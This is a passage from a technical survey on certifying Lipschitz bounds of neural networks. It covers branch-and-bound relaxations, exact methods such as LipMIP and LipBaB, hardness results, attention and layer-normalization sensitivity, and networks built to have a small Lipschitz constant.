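Branch and bound can reduce such losses. Shi and colleagues pick a neuron whose gate is unknown and create two cases, one with gate 0 and one with gate 1. They bound each case, then keep splitting the cases with the largest bounds until time runs out or no unknown gates remain. The final bound is the largest among the remaining cases. Stopping early gives a valid but looser bound.

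The choice of neuron matters because each split can double the number of cases. Shi and colleagues score a neuron by

$$\tfrac12\,(U-L)^2$$

times the coefficient that gJ has in the current bound. When the sign of J is unknown, ½(U − L)² is the area between the neuron's two lines, which a split removes. A neuron with J in [−1.5, 1.5] scores nine times as high as one with J in [−0.5, 0.5] and the same coefficient. Verifiers that bound outputs choose neurons in a similar way. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a widely used score, BaBSR, which estimates how much the bound would improve if a split made the ReLU's relaxation unnecessary.

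Taken literally, Shi and colleagues' formula gives every neuron in the last hidden layer a score of 0, because J is a fixed weight there, so U = L. The score is 0 even if the neuron's gate is unknown, as it is for both neurons of B.

Splitting B's gates doesn't lower the bound of 2. The slope is in [0, 1] when the first gate is 0 and in [1, 2] when it is 1, so the worst case is still 2. Splitting the second gate as well leaves a case with both gates at 1, whose bound is also 2. No nonzero x produces that case, but the calculation includes it because, in Shi and colleagues' description, a split leaves the other neurons unchanged.

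The bound falls to 1 if the split also tightens the other neuron's range, because exactly one neuron is then on in each case. According to *Learning to Split* (2025), branch-and-bound verifiers usually recompute ranges after a split and skip any neuron whose state this settles.

Splitting the input at zero has the same effect. On [0, 1] the ordinary forward pass finds the first neuron on and the second off, and on [−1, 0] it finds the reverse. Both pieces have a bound of 1, and so does the whole interval, because a straight walk between two inputs passes through one piece and then the other. (The kink at x = 0 is a single point and makes no difference.)

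Splitting boxes takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs, since halving the range of each of 20 inputs produces over a million boxes. Splitting a neuron avoids this, but a box only records a range for each input, so it may not be able to represent the information gained. *Learning to Split* gives an example where splitting a neuron only shows which of two inputs is larger. If x₁ and x₂ both range over [−1, 1], knowing that x₁ ≤ x₂ leaves both ranges unchanged.

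### The strip around each kink

Shi and colleagues split a neuron's range into [l, −ε] and [ε, u], with ε around 10⁻⁹, instead of splitting it exactly at zero, so that the gate is fixed in each case. This omits a thin strip of inputs around each kink, although a certified bound has to cover every input.

The omission is harmless as long as the other neurons' ranges stay the same. An input in the strip has gate 0, gate 1 or a pre-activation of exactly zero. The gate-0 and gate-1 cases both still allow every combination of the other gates that was possible before the split, including those that occur only inside the strip. When the pre-activation is zero, the derivative is a weighted average of derivatives from the two cases, so its norm can't exceed the larger of the two cases' bounds.

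That argument fails once a split also tightens the other neurons' ranges, which is the change that B needs. Consider

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x+s),\qquad s=5\times10^{-10}.$$

Both neurons are on when x is between 0 and s, so the true Lipschitz constant is 2. If we split the first neuron with ε = 10⁻⁹, the positive case contains only x ≥ 10⁻⁹, where the second neuron is off and the slope is 1. In the negative case the first neuron is off, the second is on, and the slope is again 1. The "certified" bound would be 1, half the true constant.

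In this example, the output can change by at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ more than the bound allows, but a much steeper ramp inside the strip would make the error larger. The remedy is to let the two cases meet at zero. The positive case then includes the inputs between 0 and s, the second gate remains unknown, and the bound is 2. In *ExLipBaB*, an exact branch-and-bound method, Splittgerber (2026) divides the input region into polyhedra that cover all of it and proves that only their interiors affect the constant, so the polyhedra can safely share boundaries.

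### Results on small networks

Shi and colleagues first tested networks with 16 inputs, small enough to compare with LipMIP's exact values. One of them has two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the same size as the reward models that Christiano and colleagues trained for simulated robots. The table gives this network's local bounds for boxes of different half-widths. LipMIP's time limit was 1,000 seconds, and branching stopped after about 60 seconds.

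| Half-width of the box | Exact value | Lines only | Lines and branching | RecurJac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| 0.05 | 15.71 | 16.00 | 15.82 | 16.17 |
| 0.1 | timed out | 17.45 | 16.30 | 20.25 |
| 0.2 | timed out | 40.34 | 32.70 | 65.28 |

At a half-width of 0.05, LipMIP took 404 seconds to find the exact value, while branching came within 1 percent of it in 14 seconds. The bounds loosen quickly as the box grows. At a half-width of 0.2, the linear relaxation without branching gives a worse bound than the product of the layer norms, which is 33.02 and holds for all inputs. Branching brings the local bound just below 33.02, but LipSDP's global bound, converted from the ℓ2 norm, is lower, at 27.27. Kuang and colleagues say that bound propagation in general becomes uninformative on large regions.

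The gap between methods grows with depth. With layers of 32 neurons and a depth of 4, the exact constant was 12.32, and branching gave 12.36. At a depth of 8, LipMIP timed out, branching gave 30.32, and RecurJac gave 195.16, which was worse than the product bound of 180.87. On shallow networks, the lines without branching can be looser than RecurJac. At a depth of 2, they gave 16.00, while RecurJac gave 15.45 and the exact constant was 15.42. Shi and colleagues' theorem compares relaxations for a single neuron with the same ranges, so it doesn't guarantee that their complete program gives a tighter bound than every other program on every network.

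### Results on image networks

For image classifiers, Shi and colleagues averaged the bounds over the first 100 test images. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection. In the last column, only the MNIST bounds include branching.

| Network | Product bound | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 397 |
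| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,459 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 |
| TinyImageNet, 4 layers | 1,512,185 | 24,032 | 4,557 |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 |

The original RecurJac program could not handle the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks, so Shi and colleagues ran its relaxation in their own framework. Their bounds for these networks took 11 to 137 seconds to compute.

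Branching helped far more on the small MNIST network, which has only 20 neurons in each hidden layer. It reduced the bound from 688 to 397 in under a minute. On the convolutional MNIST network, a minute of branching reduced the bound only from 5,473 to 5,459. Each split settles one gate, so a minute of splitting barely tightens the bound when many gates are unknown.

For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the bound fell from about 365 million to about 1.05 million, a factor of 348. To judge what the smaller number is worth, we can turn it into a certified radius, as for Fast-Lip. The bound of 1.05 million applies to each score separately, so the difference can change at up to twice that rate. A margin of 10 then gives a radius of

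$$\frac{10}{2\times1{,}049{,}448}\approx 0.0000048 .$$

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest change in an 8-bit image is 1/255, about 820 times larger than this radius, so the certificate doesn't cover any altered 8-bit image. The margin would have to be about 8,200 to cover a change of one brightness level. The same calculation for the small MNIST network gives a radius of about three brightness levels, which is modest but usable.

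A network may be much less sensitive than an enormous upper bound suggests. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so a Lipschitz constant of 1.05 million would mean partial derivatives averaging about 340 in absolute value. Random sampling would quickly give a lower bound for comparison, but the published tables list only upper bounds for these networks. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes the method as nearly as tight as mixed-integer programming. The tables support this for the small synthetic networks but aren't enough to tell whether it holds for the large ones.

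Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method still cannot handle networks with tens of convolutional layers. It also covers only the ℓ∞ norm. Their result for a single output is also a valid ℓ2 bound on the same box, because the ℓ2 length of a gradient never exceeds its ℓ1 length. However, this bound can be too large by a factor of √n for n inputs.

More recent research offers alternatives but does not establish how much tighter the bounds in the table could be. Xu and Sivaranjani's 2025 local semidefinite method works with ℓ2 balls and was tested on different networks, so the published numbers can't be used to rank the two methods. Kuang and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Biertümpfel and others that combines semidefinite programs with an exponential-time search. This combination may recover some of the tightness that semidefinite programs lose by ignoring biases, but its worst-case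 running time rules it out for large networks.

### Monotonicity

Bounds on derivatives can also show that an output always rises with a given input, even if the bounds are too loose to give a useful Lipschitz constant. If the lower bound on a partial derivative is positive throughout a region, the function increases in that input there, however large the upper bound is.

Shi and colleagues tested this on a network that predicts from census data whether a person has a high income. The network has four layers, with 512 neurons in each hidden layer. For each of 100 people, they varied one feature over its whole range in the data, kept the others fixed, and checked whether the derivative of the high-income score kept the same sign over that range. The table shows the percentage of people for whom each method proved that the score always increases.

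| Feature | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32 | 40 |
| Years of education | 55 | 58 |
| Capital gain | 0 | 5 |
| Capital loss | 4 | 7 |
| Hours worked per week | 95 | 98 |

Neither method proved a decreasing relationship for anyone. When a method fails to prove an increase, the score may decrease somewhere in the range, or the bounds may be too loose. The test is easier than bounding a Lipschitz constant for arbitrary changes because only one input varies. The same check would suit a reward model that scores a robot's state, for instance to prove that its score rises with forward speed while everything else stays fixed.

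Monotonicity also matters in credit scoring and insurance pricing, where, according to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), regulations require that a risk score not fall when a risk factor rises. The paper proves that checking this for an arbitrary trained network is as hard as certifying robustness, so the same solvers apply. For networks with sigmoid activations, the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial conditions holds for all real numbers. Existing checkers therefore either handle only piecewise linear networks or fail to prove some true cases.

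## Exact computation and how loose the bounds are

An upper bound alone doesn't show how loose it is. If a method returns 1,000 for some network, the true constant could be 900 or 9. Comparing the bound with the exact value would show the gap, but researchers have exact values only for small networks, and there are mathematical reasons to expect that to continue.

### Why exact values are hard to compute

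Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. No known algorithm solves any NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

A fast method might still come close to the constant on every network. Jordan and Dimakis ruled this out for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that a logic problem called 3SAT takes exponential time. Their proof turns a graph into a network. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them, and the size of the largest one is among the hardest quantities to approximate. The network has one input $x_i$ for each vertex and first clamps it to [−1, 1]:

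$$\psi(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-1 .$$

An input near 1 means that the vertex is in the set, and an input near −1 means that it is not. If vertex i has $d_i$ neighbours, a neuron in the second layer has the pre-activation

$$I_i=\psi(x_i)-\sum_{j\text{ next to }i}\psi(x_j)-(d_i+1-\varepsilon).$$

The ψ terms add up to at most $d_i+1$. For small ε, the neuron is therefore on only if $x_i$ is close to 1 and every neighbour's input is close to −1. Two neighbouring vertices can't both have their neurons on, so the vertices whose neurons are on form an independent set. The output is the sum of the terms $\mathrm{ReLU}(I_i)/(d_i+1)$. Each neuron that is on can add exactly 1 to the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, and the signs never cancel. The network's ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is therefore the size of the largest independent set.

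For three vertices in a row, a–b–c, the largest independent set is {a, c}. With inputs just inside 1, −1 and 1, the gradient is (½, −1, ½), whose ℓ1 norm is 2.

For a graph with n vertices, the answer "n" is too large by a factor of at most n. The theorem implies that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a much better factor, such as $n^{0.99}$, for networks with n inputs. (Jordan and Dimakis also state this with n as the size of the network's encoding. The proof supports the version with inputs, because a dense graph needs about n² weights.)

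Later results are stronger. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers. The argument uses the problem of deciding whether a smaller network without biases ever has a positive output. Adding a final ReLU to that network gives a function whose Lipschitz constant is 0 if the output is never positive, and greater than 0 otherwise. Any method that approximates the constant within a guaranteed factor could therefore tell the two cases apart.

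Restricting the number of inputs helps only if the network is also shallow. One hidden layer of n neurons with d inputs creates at most about $n^d$ linear pieces, which a computer can list when d is 2 or 3. Deep networks can have exponentially many pieces even with one input. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) uses such a network to divide an interval into $2^n$ parts, one for each way of setting n variables to true or false. The slope on each part is proportional to the number of two-variable conditions that the setting satisfies. Finding the steepest part therefore solves MAX-2SAT, a known hard problem, so even computing the Lipschitz constant to within about 5 percent is NP-hard.

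Lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant are also easier to check than upper bounds. A steep gradient at one input proves that the constant is at least a certain size, and a single backward pass is enough to check it. Jordan and Dimakis note that the corresponding question about upper bounds is coNP-complete, so short proofs of tight upper bounds probably don't exist for every network.

Any fast, sound method must therefore be very loose on some networks. These theorems concern the worst case, and ordinarily trained networks may be easier than networks built to encode a graph. Still, Jordan and Dimakis don't expect accurate values to be feasible to compute for networks with millions of parameters.

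### LipMIP

LipMIP, the exact method from the same paper, writes the forward and backward passes as linear constraints and asks a solver for the largest gradient norm. It first computes a range for every quantity with interval arithmetic, as Fast-Lip does. Each neuron whose gate is still unknown gets a variable a, which must be 0 or 1. If the pre-activation z lies in [l, u], the constraint

$$l\,(1-a)\;\le\;z\;\le\;u\,a$$

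makes z at least 0 when a = 1 and at most 0 when a = 0. (The version printed in the paper leaves no permitted gate for pre-activations between −1 and 0, which looks like a misprint.)

Both passes also multiply numbers by gates. For a number t in [l, u], four linear inequalities express the product y = at:

$$t-u(1-a)\le y\le t-l(1-a),\qquad l\,a\le y\le u\,a .$$

When a = 1, the constraints force y to equal t, and when a = 0, they force y to be 0. LipMIP uses them once with the neuron's pre-activation as t, which gives the ReLU's output, and once with the derivative from the layer above as t. It uses the same a both times, so the gates in the backward pass have to match those of some actual input. The absolute values in the ℓ1 norm of the gradient need further binary variables where a derivative's sign is unknown.

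Letting every a take any value between 0 and 1 turns the problem into a linear program, which computers solve quickly. This relaxation, which Jordan and Dimakis call LipLP, is sound because it only adds possibilities. Considered apart from the other constraints, the four inequalities for a product then allow exactly the region between the two lines that Shi and colleagues later used for gJ.

To get the exact value, the solver applies branch and bound to the binary variables, so stopping early still gives a valid upper bound. On networks trained on synthetic data, Jordan and Dimakis reported these averages:

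| Stopping rule | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LipLP only | 2,088 | 0.03 s |
| Gap of at most 100% | 742 | 15 s |
| Gap of at most 10% | 485 | 51 s |
| Gap of at most 1% | 449 | 60 s |
| Exact | 446 | 60 s |

The solver reduced its upper bound from almost five times the true constant to less than twice the constant in a quarter of the full running time. Stopping when the gap between the upper bound and the best value found so far reached 10 percent saved only about nine seconds.

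### When LipMIP's answer is too high

LipMIP can return too high a value for a network that isn't in general position. For B it returns 2, because the input x = 0 satisfies the constraints for setting both gates to 1.

Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024), in *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem*, give the same example shifted by one and show how to detect the error. They solve a second program in which every pre-activation must stay at least a small distance from zero. This excludes the kink, and the program returns 1 for B. Its result is always a lower bound on the true constant, because it comes from gates that real inputs produce. If the two programs return the same value, that value is exact.

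If the distance is too large, the program can miss the true constant. The function ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) has constant 1, which it reaches only between −1 and 1. If every pre-activation must be more than 1 away from zero, no input in that interval qualifies, and the program returns 0. Sbihi and colleagues prove that the lower value converges to the true constant as the distance shrinks, provided that no pre-activation is exactly zero throughout a region with positive volume. Their programs multiply unknowns directly, which makes the constraints quadratic and allows the ℓ2 norm. They ran no experiments, so it isn't clear how fast these programs are in practice.

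### LipBaB

LipBaB, the method of Bhowmick and colleagues, divides the input region instead of solving one large program. It picks an undecided neuron from the earliest layer that has one. That neuron's pre-activation is a linear function of the input, so LipBaB can cut the region along the plane where it is zero. It then uses linear programs to check whether the cut also settled other neurons. LipBaB bounds each part with interval arithmetic and keeps cutting the part with the largest bound. Once that part has no undecided neurons, the network is linear there and the bound is exact.

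The parts don't include the planes between them, so LipBaB never evaluates B at zero. One neuron is on in each part, so the computed Lipschitz constant is 1. LipBaB works for every ℓp norm and can also compute global constants. Splittgerber's ExLipBaB extends the approach to other piecewise linear activations, including GroupSort.

The largest network in Bhowmick and colleagues' tests had 10 inputs and three hidden layers of 30 neurons. In a box with sides of 0.1, interval arithmetic gave an ℓ2 bound of 139.8 in 0.2 seconds. The exact constant was 19.5, which took 79 seconds to find. Rounding can occasionally lead the linear-program solver to accept a gate pattern that no input produces, which may make the reported constant too high.

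### How far off the other methods are

Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to measure the errors of seven other methods, with inputs in the ℓ∞ norm. They trained 20 MNIST networks to tell 1s from 7s, each with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and tested each in 20 boxes of half-width 0.1 around random points. The networks for synthetic data had 10 inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 neurons (the appendix gives 30 for the last), and they were tested over the whole unit cube.

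| Method | Result | MNIST error | MNIST time | Synthetic error | Synthetic time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled gradients | Lower bound | −42% | 0.3 s | −33% | 0.3 s |
| CLEVER | Estimate | −37% | 21 s | +28% | 1.8 s |
| LipMIP | Exact | 0 | 69 s | 0 | 39 s |
| LipLP | Upper bound | +39% | 0.2 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| Fast-Lip | Upper bound | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP-Network | Unsound | +114% | 21 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
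| SeqLip | Estimate | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% | 0.02 s |
| Product bound | Upper bound | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% | under 0.001 s |

The size of the region explains much of the difference between the two experiments. LipLP and Fast-Lip can identify far fewer gates as always on or always off in the whole unit cube than in a small box, and their bounds rise to almost five times the true constant. LipSDP's bound is global, so a larger region doesn't loosen it.

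The comparison is unfair to LipSDP because LipSDP bounds the ℓ2 norm of the gradient, and Jordan and Dimakis multiplied its result by √n to get a Lipschitz bound for the ℓ∞ norm. That factor is 28 for MNIST and about 3.2 for the synthetic data. The conversion is tight only if all the partial derivatives have the same absolute value, so part of the 114 percent comes from the conversion. The same problem affects SeqLip and the product bound.

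In a separate test with the ℓ1 norm on MNIST, LipSDP's reported error was about 16,000 percent. Most of this error came from an unnecessary factor of 28 that Jordan and Dimakis describe applying to the ℓ2 bound. The largest entry of a gradient never exceeds its ℓ2 length, so an ℓ2 bound already holds for the ℓ1 norm. Dividing the reported bound by 28 leaves an error of about 480 percent.

The table may also understate the errors, because the experiments used LipSDP-Network, the version that Pauli and colleagues later showed to be unsound. A sound version optimizes over a smaller set of multipliers and can't give a smaller bound, so its errors would have been at least as large as those in the table.

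### Sampling, CLEVER and SeqLip

The sampled lower bound in the table is the largest gradient norm at 1,000 random points. Its accuracy depends on how much of the region the steepest pieces occupy, which nobody knows in advance. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) repeated the MNIST comparison on smaller networks. For a network with one hidden layer of 8 neurons, 5,000 samples came within 0.007 percent of the exact value, but for one with two layers of 20, 150,000 samples fell 21 percent short.

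They also tried sampling more often where steep gradients seemed likely. Their method divides the region into boxes and favours those where the gradients so far have been large or varied, or where few samples have been taken. On the network with two layers of 20, this reduced the shortfall from 21 to 17 percent but took almost four times as long.

CLEVER estimates how much the samples have missed. In Jordan and Dimakis' tests, it drew 500 batches of 1,024 points and kept the largest gradient norm from each batch. It then fitted a reverse Weibull distribution, a curve with a finite upper end, to those 500 maxima and used the upper end as its estimate of the Lipschitz constant. The estimate can be too low if no batch reaches the steepest piece, as in Goodfellow's staircase example, or too high if the fitted curve extends too far. On MNIST, CLEVER used 512 times as many gradients as plain sampling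 but reduced the average shortfall only from 42 to 37 percent.

Virmaux and Scaman's SeqLip refines the product bound by taking some account of the gates. It splits the network into one problem per layer of gates, finds the gate pattern that makes each part stretch its input the most, and multiplies the results. For a network with one hidden layer and one input, this means choosing the gates that give the largest slope, so SeqLip would give 1 for A and 2 for B. The result is an upper bound if the search covers every gate pattern, but that is impractical for wide layers. The practical version instead uses a greedy search, which changes one gate at a time as long as the result improves.

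A greedy search can stop too early. Take

$$f(x)=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x),$$

whose slope is −4 between 0 and 1, and start with all gates at 0. Turning on the first neuron gives a slope of 3, the best single change. Turning on either of the others would then reduce it to 1, so the search stops at 3, although the true constant is 4. Jordan and Dimakis therefore class greedy SeqLip as a heuristic, even though its results in their tests were too high on average.

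Virmaux and Scaman found that SeqLip gave values up to eight times smaller than the product bound. For large image networks such as AlexNet, both values were still extremely large, and the researchers could not tell whether the true Lipschitz constants were also large.

### What exact values reveal about training

Exact values let researchers study how training changes sensitivity without confusing changes in the network with changes in a method's error. Jordan and Dimakis trained networks with two inputs and hidden layers of 20, 40 and 20 neurons, and computed the exact Lipschitz constant over the unit square every 25 epochs (passes through the training data). The constant rose during training. The absolute errors of the other methods also rose, so their results would have exaggerated the change or hidden part of it.

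They then compared several regularization methods. An ℓ2 weight penalty, which discourages large weights, produced a higher Lipschitz constant than no penalty. This is surprising because smaller weights reduce the product bound. Adversarial training, which replaces each training example with a version altered to increase the network's error, lowered the constant the most. The experiment used one architecture and one artificial dataset of 256 points, so it is weak evidence about which method works best elsewhere.

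In a further experiment on trained networks, widening the layers raised the exact constant only slightly, while the errors of the faster methods kept growing. Adding layers raised the constant roughly exponentially. In untrained networks with layers of 64 neurons, Nazarov and colleagues found that the constant instead fell sharply as they added layers, so results for random weights may not carry over to trained ones.

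### The largest networks solved exactly

In these tests, Nazarov and colleagues gave each method 60 seconds. The largest network that LipMIP solved in that time had three untrained hidden layers of 64 neurons each, or 192 in total, while LipSDP handled nine such layers.

Trained networks can be much harder to solve exactly. After 300 seconds, LipMIP had not finished on an MNIST network with only 40 hidden neurons, in five layers of 8. Its upper bound by then was 520, looser than the 429 that LipSDP found in 11 seconds. The largest sampled gradient norm was 94. Nazarov and colleagues conclude from such gaps that LipSDP's bounds are very loose, but without exact values, the gaps could also arise because the sampled norms are far too low.

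Exact computation can also take longer over a larger region. In Shi and colleagues' tests, doubling the width of the box made LipMIP run out of time on a network the size of Christiano and colleagues' reward models for simulated robots.

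## Attention, and networks trained to have a small constant

Most language reward models are transformers, and attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, has no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs. Some researchers therefore bound its constant over a limited region of inputs. Others change the architecture and training so that the whole network has a known constant from the start. This works for image classifiers but has so far made language models much less accurate.

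### Why attention has no finite global constant

An attention layer receives N tokens, each a vector $x_i$. It scores every pair of tokens with a learned matrix A, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for token i is a weighted average of all the tokens after multiplication by a second learned matrix, $W_V$:

$$y_i=\sum_j p_{ij}\,W_V^\top x_j,\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{e^{x_i^\top A x_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_i^\top A x_k}} .$$

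The tokens therefore appear both in the weights and in the values that the weights multiply. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih used this in 2021 to prove that the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. They derived its Jacobian, which Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, restate. Suppose each token is a single number, $W_V=1$ and A = 1. If token i is 0, all its scores are 0 and its weights are all 1/N. The derivative of its output with respect to the token itself is then

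$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_i}=\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N)+\frac1N .$$

The variance of the tokens can be as large as we like, so the derivative can be too.

For the tokens s, −s and 0, the derivative is (1 + 2s²)/3. It equals 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. When the third token moves from 0 to a small δ, its scores with the other two change by sδ and −sδ, which shifts weight from −s to s. This shift and the distance between the two values are both proportional to s, so their product gives the s² term. The output stays between −s and s, so this steep stretch is only about 1/s wide.

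*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a survey of networks with built-in bounds, notes that the Jacobian is unbounded in every ℓp norm. Luo and colleagues infer the same from known upper bounds that grow with the input. Such growth doesn't prove that the Jacobian is unbounded, since an upper bound can be loose, but the three-token example does.

### Bounds on a ball of inputs

If no token is longer than R, the constant is finite. Castin, Ablin and Peyré proved in 2024 that the ℓ2 constant is then at most

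$$\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|_2\sqrt{\|A\|_2^2R^4(4N+1)+N}.$$

Yudin and colleagues' paper contains a slightly tighter version:

$$\|W_V\|_2\,\sqrt N\,\big(1+2R^2\|A\|_2\big).$$

With both matrix norms set to 1, the formulas give these values:

| Tokens N | Radius R | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 39 | 30 |
| 100 | 10 | 3,468 | 2,010 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 387 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 34,642 | 20,100 |

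The three-token example shows why the bounds grow with R². The factor √N arises because many outputs can depend on one token. If all N tokens put their full weight on the same token, moving that token by 1 moves all N outputs by 1, and the ℓ2 length of the combined change is √N. An earlier bound, by Hu and colleagues, grew at least as fast as N².

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, report when the √N growth is real. It is tight for sequences of up to $1+e^{2R^2\gamma}$ tokens, where γ is a number computed from the eigenvalues of A. For γ = 1 that means about 8 tokens at R = 1, about 3,000 at R = 2 and over 60 million at R = 3. For longer sequences there is a bound that doesn't depend on N at all,

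$$\|W_V\|_2\,(1+3\|A\|_2R^2)\,e^{2\|A\|_2R^2},$$

but it grows exponentially with R². With matrix norms of 1 it is about 30 at R = 1, which beats the 2025 formula once there are more than about 100 tokens. At R = 10 it is about 10⁸⁹.

None of these formulas uses the attention weights themselves. The main theorem of Yudin and colleagues does. At a given input X, the matrix whose rows are the tokens, they bound the norm of the Jacobian by

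$$\|W_V\|_2\Big(\|P\|_2+2\,\|X\|_2^2\,\|A\|_2\,\max_i\|M(p_i)\|_2\Big),\qquad M(p)=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top .$$

P is the matrix of weights and $p_i$ is its i-th row. The first term covers changes in the values while the weights stay fixed, and the second covers changes in the weights. M(p) is the Jacobian of softmax. Its norm is at most ½, which it reaches when two tokens share the weight equally. The norm is 0 when one token has all the weight and 1/N when all N tokens have the same weight. Attention is therefore least sensitive when its weights are very concentrated or very even.

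On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, each split into 196 tokens, this bound was tighter than the earlier ones in a large vision transformer. But it holds only at the input where one evaluates it, and the attention weights can be very different at nearby inputs. With the tokens 10, −10 and x, almost all the weight is on the first token when x = 1, and the derivative of the third output with respect to x is about 0.009. At x = 0, the derivative is 67. A ball of radius 1 around the first input contains the second, so the small derivative at its centre doesn't bound the derivative throughout the ball. Yudin and colleagues note that continuity extends their bound to some neighbourhood of each input, but continuity alone doesn't determine how large that neighbourhood is.

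They also used the theorem to design a penalty, JaSMin, which pushes the attention weights away from the sensitive middle range during training. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one version of the penalty raised accuracy under a standard four-step attack from 13.1 to 18.9 percent but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.1 to 88.8 percent. Under a stronger attack with half the budget, accuracy rose only from 2.1 to 3.6 percent.

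### Layer normalization

Transformers usually contain layer normalization, which subtracts the mean μ of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Leaving out a learned scale and shift, it computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}},$$

where σ² is the variance of the entries and ε is a small constant, often 10⁻⁵. The operation amplifies small differences when the entries are nearly equal. With ε = 0, it turns the token (t, −t) into (1, −1) for every positive t and into (−1, 1) for every negative t, so it jumps at t = 0 and has no Lipschitz constant. With ε = 10⁻⁵ the constant is finite but can reach 1/√ε, or about 316. Two normalizations in each of 12 layers would contribute a factor of up to 10⁶⁰ to a product bound.

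Normalization also helps by limiting the length of the tokens that enter the attention layer. A normalized token with 4,096 entries has length at most 64. A transformer that normalizes before each attention layer, with ε above zero, therefore has a finite global Lipschitz constant, but the bounds on it are far too large to use. For 1,000 such tokens and matrix norms of 1, the 2025 formula gives about 260,000 for a single attention layer, before the factor from normalization.

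A local bound can avoid the worst case if the variance stays away from zero. Layer normalization has a constant of at most 1/σ where the standard deviation is σ, and moving a token with D entries by a distance r lowers σ by at most r/√D. For a token with 4,096 entries and standard deviation 1, the standard deviation is at least 0.5 everywhere within a distance of 32, so the constant there is at most 2. This is harder deeper in the network because the certified region around each token widens from layer to layer. Once its radius reaches σ√D, the region may include tokens with zero variance, for which the only available bound is 1/√ε.

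### Residual blocks

Each attention layer in a transformer is followed by a small feed-forward network (the MLP). Both sit inside residual blocks, which add a layer's output to its input, so a block with layer φ computes x + φ(x). By the sum rule, the block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 + Lip(φ), as Luo and colleagues note. Twelve attention layers and twelve MLPs make 24 blocks. If each φ has constant 1, the bound for the whole stack is 2²⁴, or about 17 million. The bound is exact if every φ returns its input unchanged, because each block then doubles its input.

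The rule can also give a bound that is much too large. For φ(x) = −2ReLU(x) it gives 3, but x − 2ReLU(x) equals −|x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1.

One remedy is to average instead of adding. With n blocks, the network computes

$$\Big(1-\tfrac1n\Big)x+\tfrac1n\,\varphi(x),$$

whose constant is at most 1 whenever φ has constant at most 1. Larger layer constants still compound, but more slowly. If each of 24 layers has constant 2, the averaged blocks give a bound of about 2.7, while ordinary residual blocks give 3²⁴, or about 280 billion.

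### Building the bound into the network

One can restrict a network's weights during training so that every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, instead of training the network freely and bounding it afterwards. The product bound, which is very loose for ordinary networks, is then at most 1. The restriction need not change a classifier's decisions, since dividing all its scores by its Lipschitz constant leaves the labels the same. But it forces training to separate the classes without relying on steep slopes.

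For a network with ℓ2 constant L, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius of a prediction as

$$\frac{\text{highest score}-\text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The factor √2 appears because the difference between two scores can change √2 times as fast as the whole output vector. The survey compares two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2, but a change to the photograph of length about 0.07 reduced it to zero. A network with a built-in constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.34.

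Spectral normalization, the simplest way to restrict a layer, divides the weight matrix by its spectral norm. This makes the largest singular value 1, but it also shrinks all the others by the same factor, so singular values of 4 and 1 become 1 and 0.25. After ten such layers, a signal in the weaker direction has shrunk by a factor of about a million.

Orthogonal layers avoid this because all their singular values equal 1. The survey groups the ways of obtaining them by where they intervene:

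- A penalty in the training loss, $\|W^\top W-I\|^2$, pulls each matrix towards orthogonality. The matrices end up only approximately orthogonal, so the bound isn't strict.
- A formula can turn any unrestricted matrix θ into an orthogonal one, for instance $W=\exp(\theta-\theta^\top)$. For a 2 × 2 matrix the result is a rotation, and training adjusts the angle.
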